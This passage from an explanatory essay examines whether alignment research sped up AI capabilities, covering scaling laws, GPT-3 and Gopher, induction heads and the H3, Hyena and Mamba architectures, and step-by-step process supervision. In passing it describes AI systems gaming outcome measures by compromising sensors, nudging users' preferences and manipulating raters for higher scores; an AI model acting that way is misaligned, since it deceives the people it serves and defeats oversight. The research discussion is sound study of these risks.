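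Results like these reduce the risk of a large investment. A developer can train some small models cheaply, fit a line to their losses, and estimate the loss of a much larger model before paying to train it.

### How to spend a computing budget

Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, where D is the number of tokens the model processes. A developer with a fixed computing budget must therefore choose between a larger model and more text. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that most of any increase in computing should go into a larger model, and that developers should stop training well before the model has learned all it can. By their estimate, the best model size grows as the 0.73 power of computing, and the amount of text as the 0.27 power. With 100 times as much computing, a developer would make the model about 29 times larger and train it on about 3.5 times as much text.

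GPT-3 fits this advice. Its training took 3,640 petaflop/s-days (a petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations a second for a day). For a model of its size, that implies about 300 billion training tokens, or fewer than two per parameter.

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and co-authors at DeepMind concluded instead that model size and training text should grow in equal proportion. They trained a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. It outperformed DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and used about the same amount of computing. At Chinchilla's ratio, OpenAI would have used GPT-3's computing to train a model of about 50 billion parameters on about a trillion tokens.

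Papers such as *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) have studied the disagreement. One likely cause is that Kaplan and colleagues left the embedding, a table that turns each token into numbers the network can use, out of their parameter counts because the curves looked cleaner without it. By their formulas, a model with two layers of width 128 has about 6.6 million parameters in the embedding and 0.4 million in everything else, while in a model the size of GPT-2 the embedding is about 5% of the total. Leaving it out therefore made small models look much smaller than they were, so the ideal model size seemed to grow faster with computing than it does.

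For about two years, developers who followed the published rule built models that were too large for the amount of training text they used. The finding that loss falls smoothly and predictably with scale has lasted, but it was less original than the rule.

### Who had the idea

Joel Hestness and co-authors at the Chinese search company Baidu had reported in 2017 that error falls as a power law with the amount of training data. They found the pattern in translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. Kaplan and colleagues applied the approach to Transformers, the type of network behind the GPT models. They covered a very wide range of sizes and added rules for allocating a fixed amount of computation.

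Kaplan and McCandlish led that research, and Dario Amodei "provided guidance throughout the project", according to the paper's list of contributions. Amodei was the lead author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, ran OpenAI's safety team and now heads Anthropic. He had worked on speech recognition at Baidu before joining OpenAI, so his confidence in scale may come as much from that experience as from his interest in safety.

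The data had been published by 2017, but few people concluded from them that scaling might take AI very far. According to *What just happened?*, Amodei argued this at length in an unreleased document from about 2018. Ngo also remembers Jan Leike, then at DeepMind, telling its safety team in 2019 that artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work) might be about six years away. Almost nobody else at DeepMind agreed, apart from its co-founder Shane Legg. Amodei and Leike predicted the direction of progress better than their colleagues, though Ngo points out that both expected AGI to have arrived by now.

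Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made a similar argument in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". Other companies were also building larger models. Google's T5 had up to 11 billion parameters in 2019, and Microsoft announced Turing-NLG, which had 17 billion, in February 2020. A model of GPT-3's size would probably have followed within a year or two.

All this may seem more obvious in hindsight than it was at the time. *Scaling hypothesis revisited*, an essay on the writer Gwern Branwen's website, mocks researchers who came to dismiss GPT-3's results as boringly predictable. By then several organisations had trained their own versions of GPT-3, and DeepMind and Google Brain had made scaling a priority.

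### Why OpenAI studied scaling and when it published

There is less evidence of a safety motive for the scaling-laws paper than for RLHF. Its abstract and introduction describe an empirical study of what determines a language model's performance, and neither mentions safety. Someone worried about AI might still want such results because they help predict when powerful systems will arrive. OpenAI's Foresight Team had that kind of interest. 80,000 Hours' *Danny Hernandez on forecasting and the drivers of AI progress*, an interview with a team member who had come from the funder Open Philanthropy, covers the team's measurements of computing use and efficiency. Hernandez hoped that figures like these would help people understand what drives AI progress and make debates about its future better informed. But predicting how good a larger model will be also helps developers decide whether to build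 it.

It is unclear whether Amodei wanted the results published. Ngo originally described him as unwilling to hold back even the scaling-laws paper, in contrast to outsiders who had kept useful ideas to themselves. He retracted this after two comments appeared under *What just happened?*. According to one, OpenAI had withheld the paper for about six months. In the other, the commenter reported hearing some years earlier from an unnamed "well-placed source" that Amodei had opposed publication.

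Ngo replied that he had no inside information and had inferred Amodei's attitude from Amodei's role as team leader and senior author of the paper. He is still puzzled that a paper would come out against its team leader's wishes, and suspects the source was too charitable to Amodei.

Neither comment is strong evidence. A company might delay a paper for six months to avoid speeding up the field or to keep a lead over its competitors. *OpenAI Under Fire*, a summary of a 2020 report by the journalist Karen Hao, describes OpenAI as growing more secretive in general, which fits both explanations. Still, the comments were enough to rebut a charge that itself rested on inference. Even if OpenAI delayed the paper out of caution, the delay would have slowed only other developers, since OpenAI could use the results in the meantime.

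### The push for GPT-2 and GPT-3

The first GPT was mainly the project of Alec Radford and Ilya Sutskever. According to *What just happened?*, Amodei pushed to scale it up to GPT-2 and then GPT-3, in large part by arguing that larger models would help alignment research. Hao's book *Empire of AI* reports that in 2019 he said he wanted a language model that people could give feedback to and that was strong enough for "a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences". He also told Hao that nobody knew what AGI would look like, so OpenAI looked for systems that presented some of the same difficulties, hoping that handling those well would prepare it for AGI.

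Irving, the RLHF researcher who later built Sparrow, supported the plan. In *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby quotes him recalling that his colleagues had struggled to get language models to follow instructions, and then decided to "just make the language models stronger". Mallaby also lists Christiano as a supporter, but Christiano told Ngo that he had not supported scaling up GPT-2, and Ngo understands that Christiano opposed it inside the company. So two of the main developers of RLHF disagreed about whether their research justified building larger models.

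Amodei then led the scaling of GPT-3's training to 10,000 Nvidia V100 chips. Ngo believes Amodei had a second reason for this, to increase OpenAI's lead over China. OpenAI also had an ordinary strategic reason. It had far less money and fewer staff than DeepMind, so it had a better chance if it bet heavily on one simple idea than if it competed across the whole field.

Later events partly supported the claim that alignment research needed stronger models. OpenAI used GPT-2 and GPT-3 for its RLHF experiments, much as Amodei had said it would. Christiano's more ambitious methods, such as AI debate, mostly worked poorly even on GPT-3. But this kind of argument can be repeated indefinitely, because each disappointing experiment becomes a reason to train a larger model. It also shows only that safety researchers needed a strong model to study, and they could have waited for somebody else to train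 one.

Whether OpenAI could have waited to build models on this scale depends on how soon somebody else would have built them. Hao thinks OpenAI's reasoning assumed that AGI would arrive and so helped to bring it about. In her view, only OpenAI could have produced such models, because of its billionaire backers, its ideology and the fundraising talent of its chief executive, Sam Altman. Ngo disagrees, because computing was getting cheaper for everybody.

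The large models at Google and Microsoft are evidence for Ngo's position on this point. So is *The messy secretive reality behind OpenAI's bid to save the world*, Hao's 2020 article, which attributes most of OpenAI's breakthroughs to applying far more computing power to techniques from other laboratories. Anyone could have done that once the computing power was affordable. But Ngo's position weakens his wider case against alignment researchers, because the sooner others would have trained such a model, the less Amodei's push can have sped things up.

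Christiano argues that early progress, including early growth in spending, prevents a sudden jump later. He would rather the first training run to produce transformative AI cost $10 billion than $1 billion, because a developer that had spent less would have more room to scale up suddenly. Ngo replies that the simplest model of progress suggests the opposite, because doing something earlier lets people do more later. Both can be right, since early scaling can bring powerful AI forward and also make the last stretch more gradual. People who want time for safety work then have to decide which effect matters more.

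### Irving's move to DeepMind

DeepMind had taken a different approach. Its senior scientists, including Demis Hassabis and David Silver, had strong views about which algorithms would lead to AGI. Most of the few people there who thought seriously about AGI believed that an AI would need a body, at least a simulated one. In *What just happened?*, Ngo recalls that DeepMind's only language work around 2018 and 2019 was training virtual characters to follow instructions in game-like worlds. One secretive team spent a while developing Gaia, an enormous virtual world in which agents would hunt and eat one another as animals do in evolution. The company paid relatively little attention to GPT-1 or even GPT-2.

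Mallaby writes that Irving's arrival at DeepMind from OpenAI "tipped the balance". Irving knew that OpenAI had already developed models more than ten times the size of GPT-2. He could not tell his new colleagues this outright, but he urged them to do better. He also reproduced a paper he had written at OpenAI, "Language Is Enough", which contradicted Hassabis's view that language had limited value to a system with no experience of the world it describes. Irving answered that people have that experience and have put what they learned from it into words. In 2020 he and Jack Rae started work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model.

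Irving probably gave DeepMind a head start of months, because after OpenAI published its GPT-3 paper in May 2020, competitors no longer needed an insider to know what larger models could do. He may have saved DeepMind more time by persuading its sceptical leadership, since he had seen the results at first hand and had an argument ready for Hassabis's main objection. Gopher also had important successors. Hoffmann and co-authors set out to beat it with Chinchilla, and DeepMind built Sparrow on Chinchilla.

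Ngo recalls two safety arguments for this work. One was again that good safety research required larger models. The other was that language models were a safer route to AGI than DeepMind's reinforcement learning agents, so speeding up their development would be good for safety. Ngo doubts that people believed the second argument. He writes that anyone afraid of reinforcement learning should have been slow to apply it to language models, yet alignment researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all scaled up language models and then added RLHF.

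That inference is too quick, because a person can reasonably fear an agent that learns everything by trial and error in a simulated world and be much less afraid of a model that learned from human writing and then had a short round of RLHF, with a penalty for drifting from its earlier behavior. Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's research on supervising AI in tasks that people find hard to check, defended the substance of the argument in a reply to Ngo. He thinks language models have probably been safer than the likely alternatives, partly because they produce text that roughly describes their thinking, which people can monitor. They are also useful for tasks without an automatic score, such as investigating why another AI system misbehaved. Marks works for a company that builds these models, but the advantages he lists are real. If he is right, Gopher and GPT-3 still advanced capabilities,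 but they did less harm than their effect on the pace of AI would suggest.

### Whether motive or the kind of work decides the count

Training a larger model, or working out how large to make it, improves the model's predictions but does not specifically make it pursue what its users intend. Everything in this section is therefore capabilities research when classified by the kind of work. The answer changes if the work is classified by the researchers' stated aims or by who the researchers were.

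| | Kind of work | Stated motive | People involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling laws | Capabilities | No safety aim in the abstract or introduction | Some with a safety record |
| GPT-2 and GPT-3 | Capabilities | Partly safety | Some with a safety record |
| Gopher | Capabilities | Partly safety | Some with a safety record |
| RLHF for language models | Alignment | Largely safety | Mostly alignment researchers |

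If alignment research is defined by the kind of work, this section adds no cases of it advancing capabilities, and RLHF remains the leading case. If it is defined by stated motives, GPT-2, GPT-3 and Gopher count, but only in part, since their developers also had commercial and scientific reasons. Defining it by who did the work adds the scaling laws, but it also brings back PPO and the GELU, along with most of what Anthropic has built, so the list then describes the careers of people who worry about AI more than the effects of alignment research.

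In the discussion under *What just happened?*, Ngo gives what he calls a very stylised account of how scaling came to be seen as alignment work. In this account, Christiano's early theoretical proposals addressed the hard parts of the alignment problem directly. Christiano's work on RLHF was meant to make such research possible, and Amodei's scaling was meant to help work like Christiano's. Each added step is another point where the promised benefit to alignment can fail to appear, while the gain in capabilities arrives as soon as the model is trained. This is a good reason to classify a project by how many steps separate it from the alignment problem and not by its leaders' sincerity, which outsiders can't observe.

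On that basis, GPT-3 is capabilities research with a partly safety-related purpose. It provides very little evidence about whether publishing a new method for detecting deception in AI systems would be dangerous. It is much more relevant to someone thinking of joining a company to help train larger models so that safety researchers have something to study, the plan Amodei and Irving supported and Christiano opposed.

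## Interpretability findings and new model architectures

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out which computations inside a neural network produce its behaviour. Many alignment researchers hope it will let people find dangerous tendencies in a model before they cause harm, but engineers can also use an understanding of why a network works to build a better one. Critics of the field most often cite the induction head, a mechanism that Anthropic researchers described in 2021. Within two years, designers of alternatives to the Transformer were naming it as an inspiration.

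### Attention and the induction head

A Transformer uses attention to bring information from earlier in a text to bear on the next token. For every token, the network computes a query, a key and a value, each of which is a list of numbers. It scores each token so far by how well its key matches the current token's query. With q for the query, k for a key and d for the length of the lists, the score is s = q · k / √d. The output is an average of the values, in which token j has the weight

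weight(j) = e^(s_j) / (sum of e^s over all tokens so far)

A unit that does this is an attention head, and each layer of a large model has many of them.

After the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", a reader expects "sat" to come next, and two heads in different layers can make the same prediction. The first head copies information about each token into the position after it, so the position of "sat" also holds "follows cat". The second head, in a later layer, is the induction head. At the final "cat", its query matches positions that hold "follows cat", and only the position of "sat" does. If "sat" scores 5 and the other eight tokens (counting the full stop) score 0, then "sat" receives e^5 / (e^5 + 8), or about 95%, of the weight. The head copies "sat" forward and makes it more probable as the next token. Once the model has written "sat", the same steps lead to "on" and then to the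 rest of the sentence.

If "A B" appeared earlier, the head predicts "B" when "A" recurs. This works for any A and B, including random strings that never occurred in training. It needs two layers of attention because the second head uses the first head's output.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models. In-context learning means that a model predicts better as it reads more of a text, without its parameters changing. It lets a user put a few worked examples in a prompt and have the model continue the pattern. Literal copying alone could not explain so much, so the heads must also handle loose matches, where the earlier "A" only resembles the present one. Olsson and colleagues found heads that appeared to do this.

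They followed 34 Transformers through training. Early on, every model with more than one layer went through a short phase in which in-context learning improved abruptly, and induction heads formed during the same phase. When the researchers changed the architecture so that the heads could form at a different time, the improvement moved with them. They also switched off individual heads, more than 50,000 times in total. In small models, in-context learning fell sharply without the induction heads. Their own grading of the evidence is more cautious than many later citations of it:

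| Claim about induction heads | Small models with attention only | Small models with other layers too | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, partly correlational |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

Later experiments have supported the first claim better than the second. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested three language models on artificial sequences with all their induction heads disabled. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters predicted no better than chance. The one with 3 billion did much worse than before but still beat chance. Disabling the same number of other heads made little difference. But Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt concluded in 2025 that models, especially larger ones,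 rely mainly on a different type of head for tasks they learn from examples in the prompt.

The research's stated purpose meets the test of motive. Olsson and colleagues wrote that understanding a model's internal structure might help people address current safety problems and anticipate those of more powerful systems. They also considered in-context learning itself relevant to safety, because a model that learns while it reads is harder to predict. Kaplan, McCandlish and Amodei, who had worked on the scaling laws, were among the co-authors.

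### Hungry Hungry Hippos

Attention is expensive on long texts. Each token's query has to meet the key of every earlier token, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. State space models avoid this by keeping a summary of fixed size, called the state, and updating it at each token. In the simplest form, with u for the input, x for the state and y for the output:

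x_i = A · x_(i−1) + B · u_i
y_i = C · x_i

If A is 0.5, each token's contribution to the state halves at every step, and after ten steps about a thousandth of it is left. In real models, the state has many components that fade at different rates. But A and B are the same for every token, so an important name fades as fast as a filler word.

In 2022, state space models performed worse than Transformers on text. *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao et al., 2022) used two toy tasks to investigate why. In the induction-head task, a model had to recall which token had followed a special marker earlier in the sequence. In associative recall, it read a list of pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1", then "a", and had to answer "2". The paper justified the choice of tasks by citing Olsson and colleagues' claim that the ability to solve them accounts for most in-context learning.

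Attention perfectly solved both the induction-head task and the associative recall task. Gated State Spaces (GSS), a state space model, scored 6.8% on the induction-head task, where guessing gives 5%, and 78% on associative recall. Fu and colleagues concluded that existing state space models lacked the ability to remember what came after a particular event and to compare tokens across a sequence, so they designed a new layer, H3, to do both.

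H3 combines two state space components. The first stores the last few tokens, so it still holds "a" when the model reaches "2". A multiplication then passes "2" to the second component only because "a" came just before it. The second component stores "2" for the rest of the sequence, and another multiplication releases it when "a" recurs. The first component does much the same job as the first head in an induction pair, which also records what came before each token. H3 scored 100% and 99.8% on the two tasks.

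Fu and colleagues tested whether this helped with real language by training models of about 125 million parameters on web text and measuring their perplexity. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

| Perplexity (lower is better) | No attention | Two attention layers kept |
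|---|---|---|
| GSS | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 21.0 | 19.6 |

An ordinary Transformer of the same size scored 20.6. H3 closed most of the gap without attention, which is good evidence that the toy tasks had identified a real weakness. The practical gain looks much smaller in the second column. GSS had failed the induction-head task, yet with two attention layers it also beat the Transformer and came within 0.2 of H3, presumably because those layers supplied the recall it lacked. A developer willing to keep a few attention layers would have gained very little from the part of H3 that interpretability inspired.

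### Hyena and Mamba

Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) relied on interpretability more openly in *Hyena Hierarchy*. They describe their recall and induction tasks as "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability" and cite four papers, including Anthropic's papers on induction heads. They used the tasks to identify which properties of attention a less computationally demanding substitute would need. These included an operation that depends on the content of the text and the ability of any token to affect any later one. Hyena provides these through long convolutions, which combine all earlier tokens using weights that depend on their distance, and through multiplications that depend on the input.

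The tasks then served as tests of Hyena and other models. On associative recall over 131,000 tokens, Hyena scored 97.2%, and no other model that fit in memory scored above 2.3%. The models also ranked in the same order on the toy tasks as on the Pile, a large text dataset, which suggests that a designer could use the tasks to screen ideas with little compute.

The gains on ordinary language were smaller. A Hyena model with 355 million parameters reached a perplexity of 9.2, against 9.1 for a GPT model, with about 18% less training compute. At the smaller of the two sizes tested, the saving was under 1%. Hyena ran 100 times as fast as a highly optimised version of attention on texts of 64,000 tokens, but it was slower on texts shorter than roughly 4,000 to 8,000 tokens.

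The most successful of these designs is Mamba. Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, say that they built on intuition from two toy tasks, induction heads and selective copying. In selective copying, a model must reproduce certain tokens in order while ignoring filler that appears at irregular intervals. An ordinary state space model can't do this well because it treats every token alike. Gu and Dao made the update depend on the token. In the simplest case, with x for the input and h for the state:

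g = σ(w · x + b)
h_new = (1 − g) · h_old + g · x

Here w and b are learned numbers. A word such as "um" can produce a g near 0, which leaves the state almost unchanged, while a g near 1 mostly replaces the old state with the new input. Adding this selection mechanism, with no other changes to the model, raised accuracy on selective copying from 18.3% to 97.0%. Mamba also solved the induction task on sequences of a million tokens after training on sequences of 256 tokens.

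On real text, Mamba did better than either predecessor. With 2.8 billion parameters, it averaged 63.3% on six standard tests. Pythia, an open family of Transformers trained on the same text, averaged 59.1% at that size and 61.7% with 6.9 billion parameters. But Pythia is a fairly weak baseline. Gu and Dao also compared Mamba with the best Transformer recipe they knew of, at up to about 1.3 billion parameters. They write in their introduction that Mamba exceeded such recipes, but claim only a match when they report the comparison. Mamba had a clearer advantage in speed, generating text about five times as fast as Transformers of similar size.

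### How much of this came from interpretability

All three papers report using induction or recall tasks to guide the design as well as to test it. The papers come from one research network that took up the finding and kept using it, so they are not independent cases. Tri Dao co-wrote all three, and several people who worked on H3 also worked on Hyena.

The tasks were also older than the finding. Fu and colleagues credit associative recall to a 2016 paper by Jimmy Ba, Geoffrey Hinton and co-authors, which appeared five years before Anthropic described induction heads. Selective copying adapts another task from 2016, and a 2019 paper had already used the same variation. The interpretability researchers contributed evidence that real language models depend on the skill these tasks measure. That evidence helps researchers choose among dozens of possible tests, but it is a much smaller contribution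 than designing an architecture.

Interpretability contributed even less to Mamba. Gu and Dao point out that the gates in older recurrent networks are a special case of their selection mechanism. They had worked on a state space model with a limited form of this mechanism in 2020, before anyone had published on induction heads. By their account, the main obstacle was speed, because letting the update vary with the input rules out the shortcut that made earlier state space models fast to train. They overcame it by keeping the state in the fastest part of the chip's memory, a solution that did not come from interpretability. The two designs that drew most on induction heads also did poorly on selective copying, where H3's architecture scored 57% and Hyena's about 30%.

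The finding passes the tests of motive and priority, and people building new architectures are documented to have used it. The time gained was probably small, because several other substitutes for attention, such as RWKV and RetNet, appeared during the same period, and researchers already had recall tasks available. If Olsson and colleagues had published nothing, Fu and colleagues might have started from a different puzzle or reached H3 some months later.

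### Use in leading models

*From Markov to Laplace* (2025) treats Mamba's successor, Mamba-2, as the state of the art among models of its type. Some commercial developers have also used the design. AI21's Jamba (2024) and IBM's Granite 4.0 (2025) combine Mamba-type layers with fewer attention layers, though neither was among the strongest models of its year.

There is little sign that frontier models use these architectures. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the full architectures of their best models, so outsiders can't rule this out. But the two gpt-oss models, whose parameters OpenAI released in August 2025, are Transformers with ordinary attention. The public record therefore supports only the modest claim that a safety-motivated finding helped inspire a family of efficient architectures that some developers use, mostly alongside the attention they were meant to replace. If a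 leading company has adopted such layers without disclosing it, to process long texts with less computation, the finding mattered more, though it would still be only one of several sources for the design.

### The dispute over publishing

H3 and Hyena alarmed some alignment researchers because they were actual examples of interpretability research contributing to capabilities, which had been a theoretical worry. In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, Hobbhahn and Chan (2023) wrote that interpretability could advance capabilities by producing an improvement directly, giving other researchers an idea, or providing tools that speed up their experiments. They knew of no direct improvements. As examples of interpretability giving other researchers an idea, they cited two recent papers whose authors had confirmed that the work on induction heads was a core motivation. They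 thought that interpretability had otherwise caused very few gains, since most advances in machine learning had come from broad intuitions and trial and error.

Hobbhahn and Chan did not find this reassuring, because they expected a tool to become more useful for capabilities as it became more useful for alignment. On that view, interpretability had done little for capabilities only because it was not yet very useful to anyone. They recommended that researchers decide case by case how to share their findings, showing the riskiest to a few trusted people first and publishing the rest widely.

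Nate Soares made the same point about timing more forcefully in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023). He supports interpretability research and guessed that the field was not yet close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities. But he expected that, if it became good enough to matter for humanity's prospects, it would "start stumbling across serious capabilities improvements before it saves us". He thought researchers would need to work in private before then. He proposed a network across organisations whose members would share results freely with each other and promise not to use them to advance capabilities. He also thought that anyone campaigning for secrecy should start with open capabilities research, which he considered a much bigger problem.

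A commenter on Hobbhahn and Chan's post compared the subject to quantum mechanics, which does not divide neatly into a part for reactors and a part for bombs. The commenter argued that serious progress on alignment would require understanding a game-playing network such as AlphaGo well enough to write out its algorithm by hand, and that anyone who could do that could probably improve it too.

Others argued that the field's small size favors publishing. Far fewer people work on interpretability than on capabilities, so a published result should speed up interpretability by a larger proportion. Leake used the same imbalance to argue for secrecy. The two sides disagree about how useful a typical interpretability result is to someone who only wants a stronger model. Induction heads are a mixed case, since they led to a good deal of further interpretability research, but the best-known attempts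 to apply them practically were H3 and Hyena.

James Payor, a commenter, thought that publishing Anthropic's work on the inner circuits of Transformers had probably been harmful, though he admired the work. Supporters of publication valued such work partly because it attracts talented researchers to interpretability, but Payor replied that it also attracts people who want to improve architectures, and gave Hyena as an example. Neel Nanda, a main contributor to the induction-heads paper, shared some of this concern and named induction heads as a case of a direct effect on capabilities. He still opposed secrecy because he wanted a large academic field and thought that fear of indirect effects would paralyse it. He thought choosing what to research matters more than choosing what to publish, since most work that would be directly harmful to publish is probably not worth doing.

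The most detailed case against secrecy came from the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn, who argued in a reply to Soares that people picture interpretability as a single insight that a small group could keep to itself. If progress comes instead from software tools, which improve because thousands of users report faults and add features, then secrecy would stop most of it. The writer accepted that good tools would advance capabilities, perhaps by six months over five years, but thought this was worth it for a world in which developers routinely look inside their models.

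This argument is persuasive for tools but less so for findings like the induction head, which other researchers could use after reading one paper. It also assumes that developers would use the tools to make models safer as well as stronger. Another reply to Soares suggested that the past might be a poor guide. Researchers had found most architectural improvements by tinkering, but tinkering becomes expensive as models grow, so capabilities researchers may come to rely more on understanding how models work.

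Commenters also disagreed about motive. One argued that Anthropic's interpretability team was probably under pressure to produce insights the rest of the company could use, while another expected the team to have almost complete freedom to choose its research. Neither offered direct evidence.

### Interpretability in training since 2023

If the pessimists were right about timing, better interpretability should by now have begun to produce better models. Christopher Potts, a Stanford linguist, thinks that in a broad sense it has. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, he writes that sustained study of attention has led to "numerous fundamental improvements". One of his examples is research on attention sinks, tokens that receive a large share of the attention whatever they mean. OpenAI gave each attention head in gpt-oss a learned way to attend to nothing, and cites this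 research in its description of the model.

That is better evidence of frontier uptake than anything in H3's history. But it mostly fails the test of motive, because the best-known paper on attention sinks, by Guangxuan Xiao and co-authors in 2023, was about processing long streams of text efficiently. Potts also says the useful analyses may be informal and ad hoc, unlike the structured methods that dominate interpretability research. He urges the field to look for methods with a clear path from analysis to improvement.

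Interpretability research motivated by safety has had less practical success. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists a progress report in which DeepMind's interpretability team announced negative results for sparse autoencoders on practical tasks and said it would give them lower priority. Sparse autoencoders, which had been among the field's main tools, split a network's internal activity into many features that researchers hope to interpret individually. The review also lists an attempt by Alex Turner and co-authors to steer Google's Gemini by adding learned vectors to its internal activity. This raised scores on TruthfulQA by more than 10% in early versions of Gemini 1.5. In a later version, ordinary prompting did at least as well, and the researchers ended the project.

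Part of the explanation may be that few people were trying. Stephen Casper, a researcher who has criticised the field's methods, said on the podcast AXRP (2023) that most interpretability work in AI safety aimed at basic understanding, and comparatively little at engineering. Some companies now want to change that. Goodfire's *On optimism for interpretability* describes a future in which developers use knowledge of a model's internals to build "intentionally designed systems". Goodfire sells interpretability tools, and the essay describes an ambition rather than a measured gain.

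Nanda had identified this kind of work in 2023 as the area where interpretability could most easily advance both alignment and capabilities. He mentioned using interpretability to assist RLHF, and said such methods needed testing because training might break the interpretability tools and make a model's failures harder to notice. A developer could then end up with a more capable model that was harder to check.

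Interpretability has also produced few practical results for safety. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues write in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) that many findings remain underused in applications such as medical AI because there is no standard way to verify them. They mention two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour, and a third that found both partly right. This fits Hobbhahn and Chan's suggestion that interpretability has done little for capabilities because it is not yet very useful for anything. It also means that developments since 2023 have not tested Soares's prediction, which was about what happens once the field succeeds.

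## Checking reasoning step by step

In RLHF, people usually judge a whole answer, but they can also judge each step of the reasoning behind it, which researchers call process supervision. Some alignment researchers favoured this as a safer way to train models, and in 2023 OpenAI reported that it also made a model better at mathematics. The following year OpenAI released o1, a "reasoning model" that works through a problem at length before answering. If process supervision led to o1, it is among the most important capabilities insights from alignment research, but the public evidence that it did is weak.

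### Labelling a wrong solution

Process supervision needs visible reasoning steps. In 2022, Jason Wei and co-authors at Google showed that large language models solve more reasoning problems when the prompt includes a few worked examples with the intermediate steps written out. The model then writes out its own steps, and each step becomes part of the text it reads when producing the next. This technique is called chain-of-thought prompting. Takeshi Kojima and co-authors found that adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt also helped. The Google paper was about performance, not safety. Some people say that others had known the technique earlier and kept it secret.

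Suppose a model has to find the numerator of a fraction that equals 2/5 and has a denominator 9 more than its numerator. The answer is 6, but the model makes a mistake in its third step and answers 3.

| Step | Feedback on the outcome | Feedback on the process |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Call the numerator x, so the denominator is x + 9. | Wrong | Right |
| 2. Then x / (x + 9) = 2/5, so 5x = 2(x + 9). | Wrong | Right |
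| 3. Expanding the bracket gives 5x = 2x + 9. | Wrong | Wrong |
| 4. So 3x = 9. | Wrong | Wrong, or no label |
| 5. The numerator is 3. | Wrong | Wrong, or no label |

Outcome supervision checks only the final answer and gives the whole solution the same label, so it marks every step as right when a model reaches the correct answer by bad reasoning. A reward model trained on these labels has to infer from many examples which steps cause failures. Process supervision shows where the first mistake is. Researchers differ on what to do with the later steps, which here follow correctly from a false equation.

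### The alignment argument

Ought (2022), a research organisation that was building an AI research assistant, made an early and detailed case for supervising a system's process instead of its outcomes. An outcome measure only approximates what people want, and Ought expected sufficiently capable systems to find ways to raise the measure without achieving its purpose, for example by compromising sensors or corrupting institutions. If people instead approve each part of a system's work because they understand why it makes sense, the system has no outcome measure to game.

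Ought also favored checking reasoning step by step because it hoped to advance some capabilities. Forecasts, government policies and alignment research can take years to show results, so developers can't easily train AI on their outcomes. Ought wanted AI to become good at such work at least as fast as it became good at holding people's attention or designing toxic molecules, where feedback comes quickly.

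But Ought didn't expect process supervision to win easily. In both image recognition and language processing, systems trained end to end on results had replaced the early structured systems. Ought wrote that training directly for results could almost always do better on any single measure.

### The DeepMind experiment

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) carried out what they called the first comprehensive comparison of the two methods on a language task, in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. Geoffrey Irving, who had earlier worked on RLHF and Sparrow, was a co-author. The paper cited Ought and gave its own safety example. An assistant rewarded for users' overall satisfaction has a reason to nudge them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead reward each action on its merits, the assistant gains nothing from the nudge,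 because users' later satisfaction doesn't change the reward for the earlier action.

The experiment used GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, with 7,118 for training and 1,319 for testing. Some models learned only from whether their final answers were right. Others learned to imitate complete solutions written by people, which is a form of process supervision. To train a process reward model, human labellers marked the first major mistake in 1,560 model-written solutions.

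At test time, each system wrote 96 solutions to each problem, then chose one by majority vote or with a reward model. Uesato and colleagues counted wrong answers and had people look for mistaken steps in solutions with correct answers.

| Training, and method of choosing a solution | Wrong answer | Mistaken step behind a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers only, majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
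| Full human solutions, majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only, outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Full human solutions, outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Full human solutions, process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Process supervision barely improved the answers, but it made the reasoning behind right answers much sounder. One model trained on final answers got the right number of face masks for a character to use over two days, despite writing that "there are 2 days in a day". The figures for mistaken steps are rough. The 19.8% would fall to 7.9% if both raters had to find a mistake, and rise to 31.7% if one was enough.

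The outcome reward model had apparently learned to check steps without step labels. Its judgements agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77%. Uesato and colleagues suspected that the model found it easier to recognise a sound step than to work out the answer. They warned that this might be specific to maths, where bad reasoning rarely leads to the right answer. In other areas, manipulating people might be an effective way to earn high ratings.

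On this evidence, process supervision was a safety method with little effect on capability. It was also expensive, because a full solution contains hundreds of tokens, while a final answer contains one to four.

### "Let's Verify Step by Step"

OpenAI reached a different conclusion with a larger experiment. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used the harder problems of the MATH dataset and models built from GPT-4. Human labellers marked about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The researchers mostly showed them wrong solutions that the current reward model had rated highly, because each had to contain a mistake the model had missed. In a smaller simulation, choosing solutions in roughly this way made labelling about 2.6 times as efficient.

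The resulting process reward model estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies these probabilities to score the solution. A five-step solution with 0.95 at every step scores about 0.77. If one step falls to 0.1, the score drops to about 0.08.

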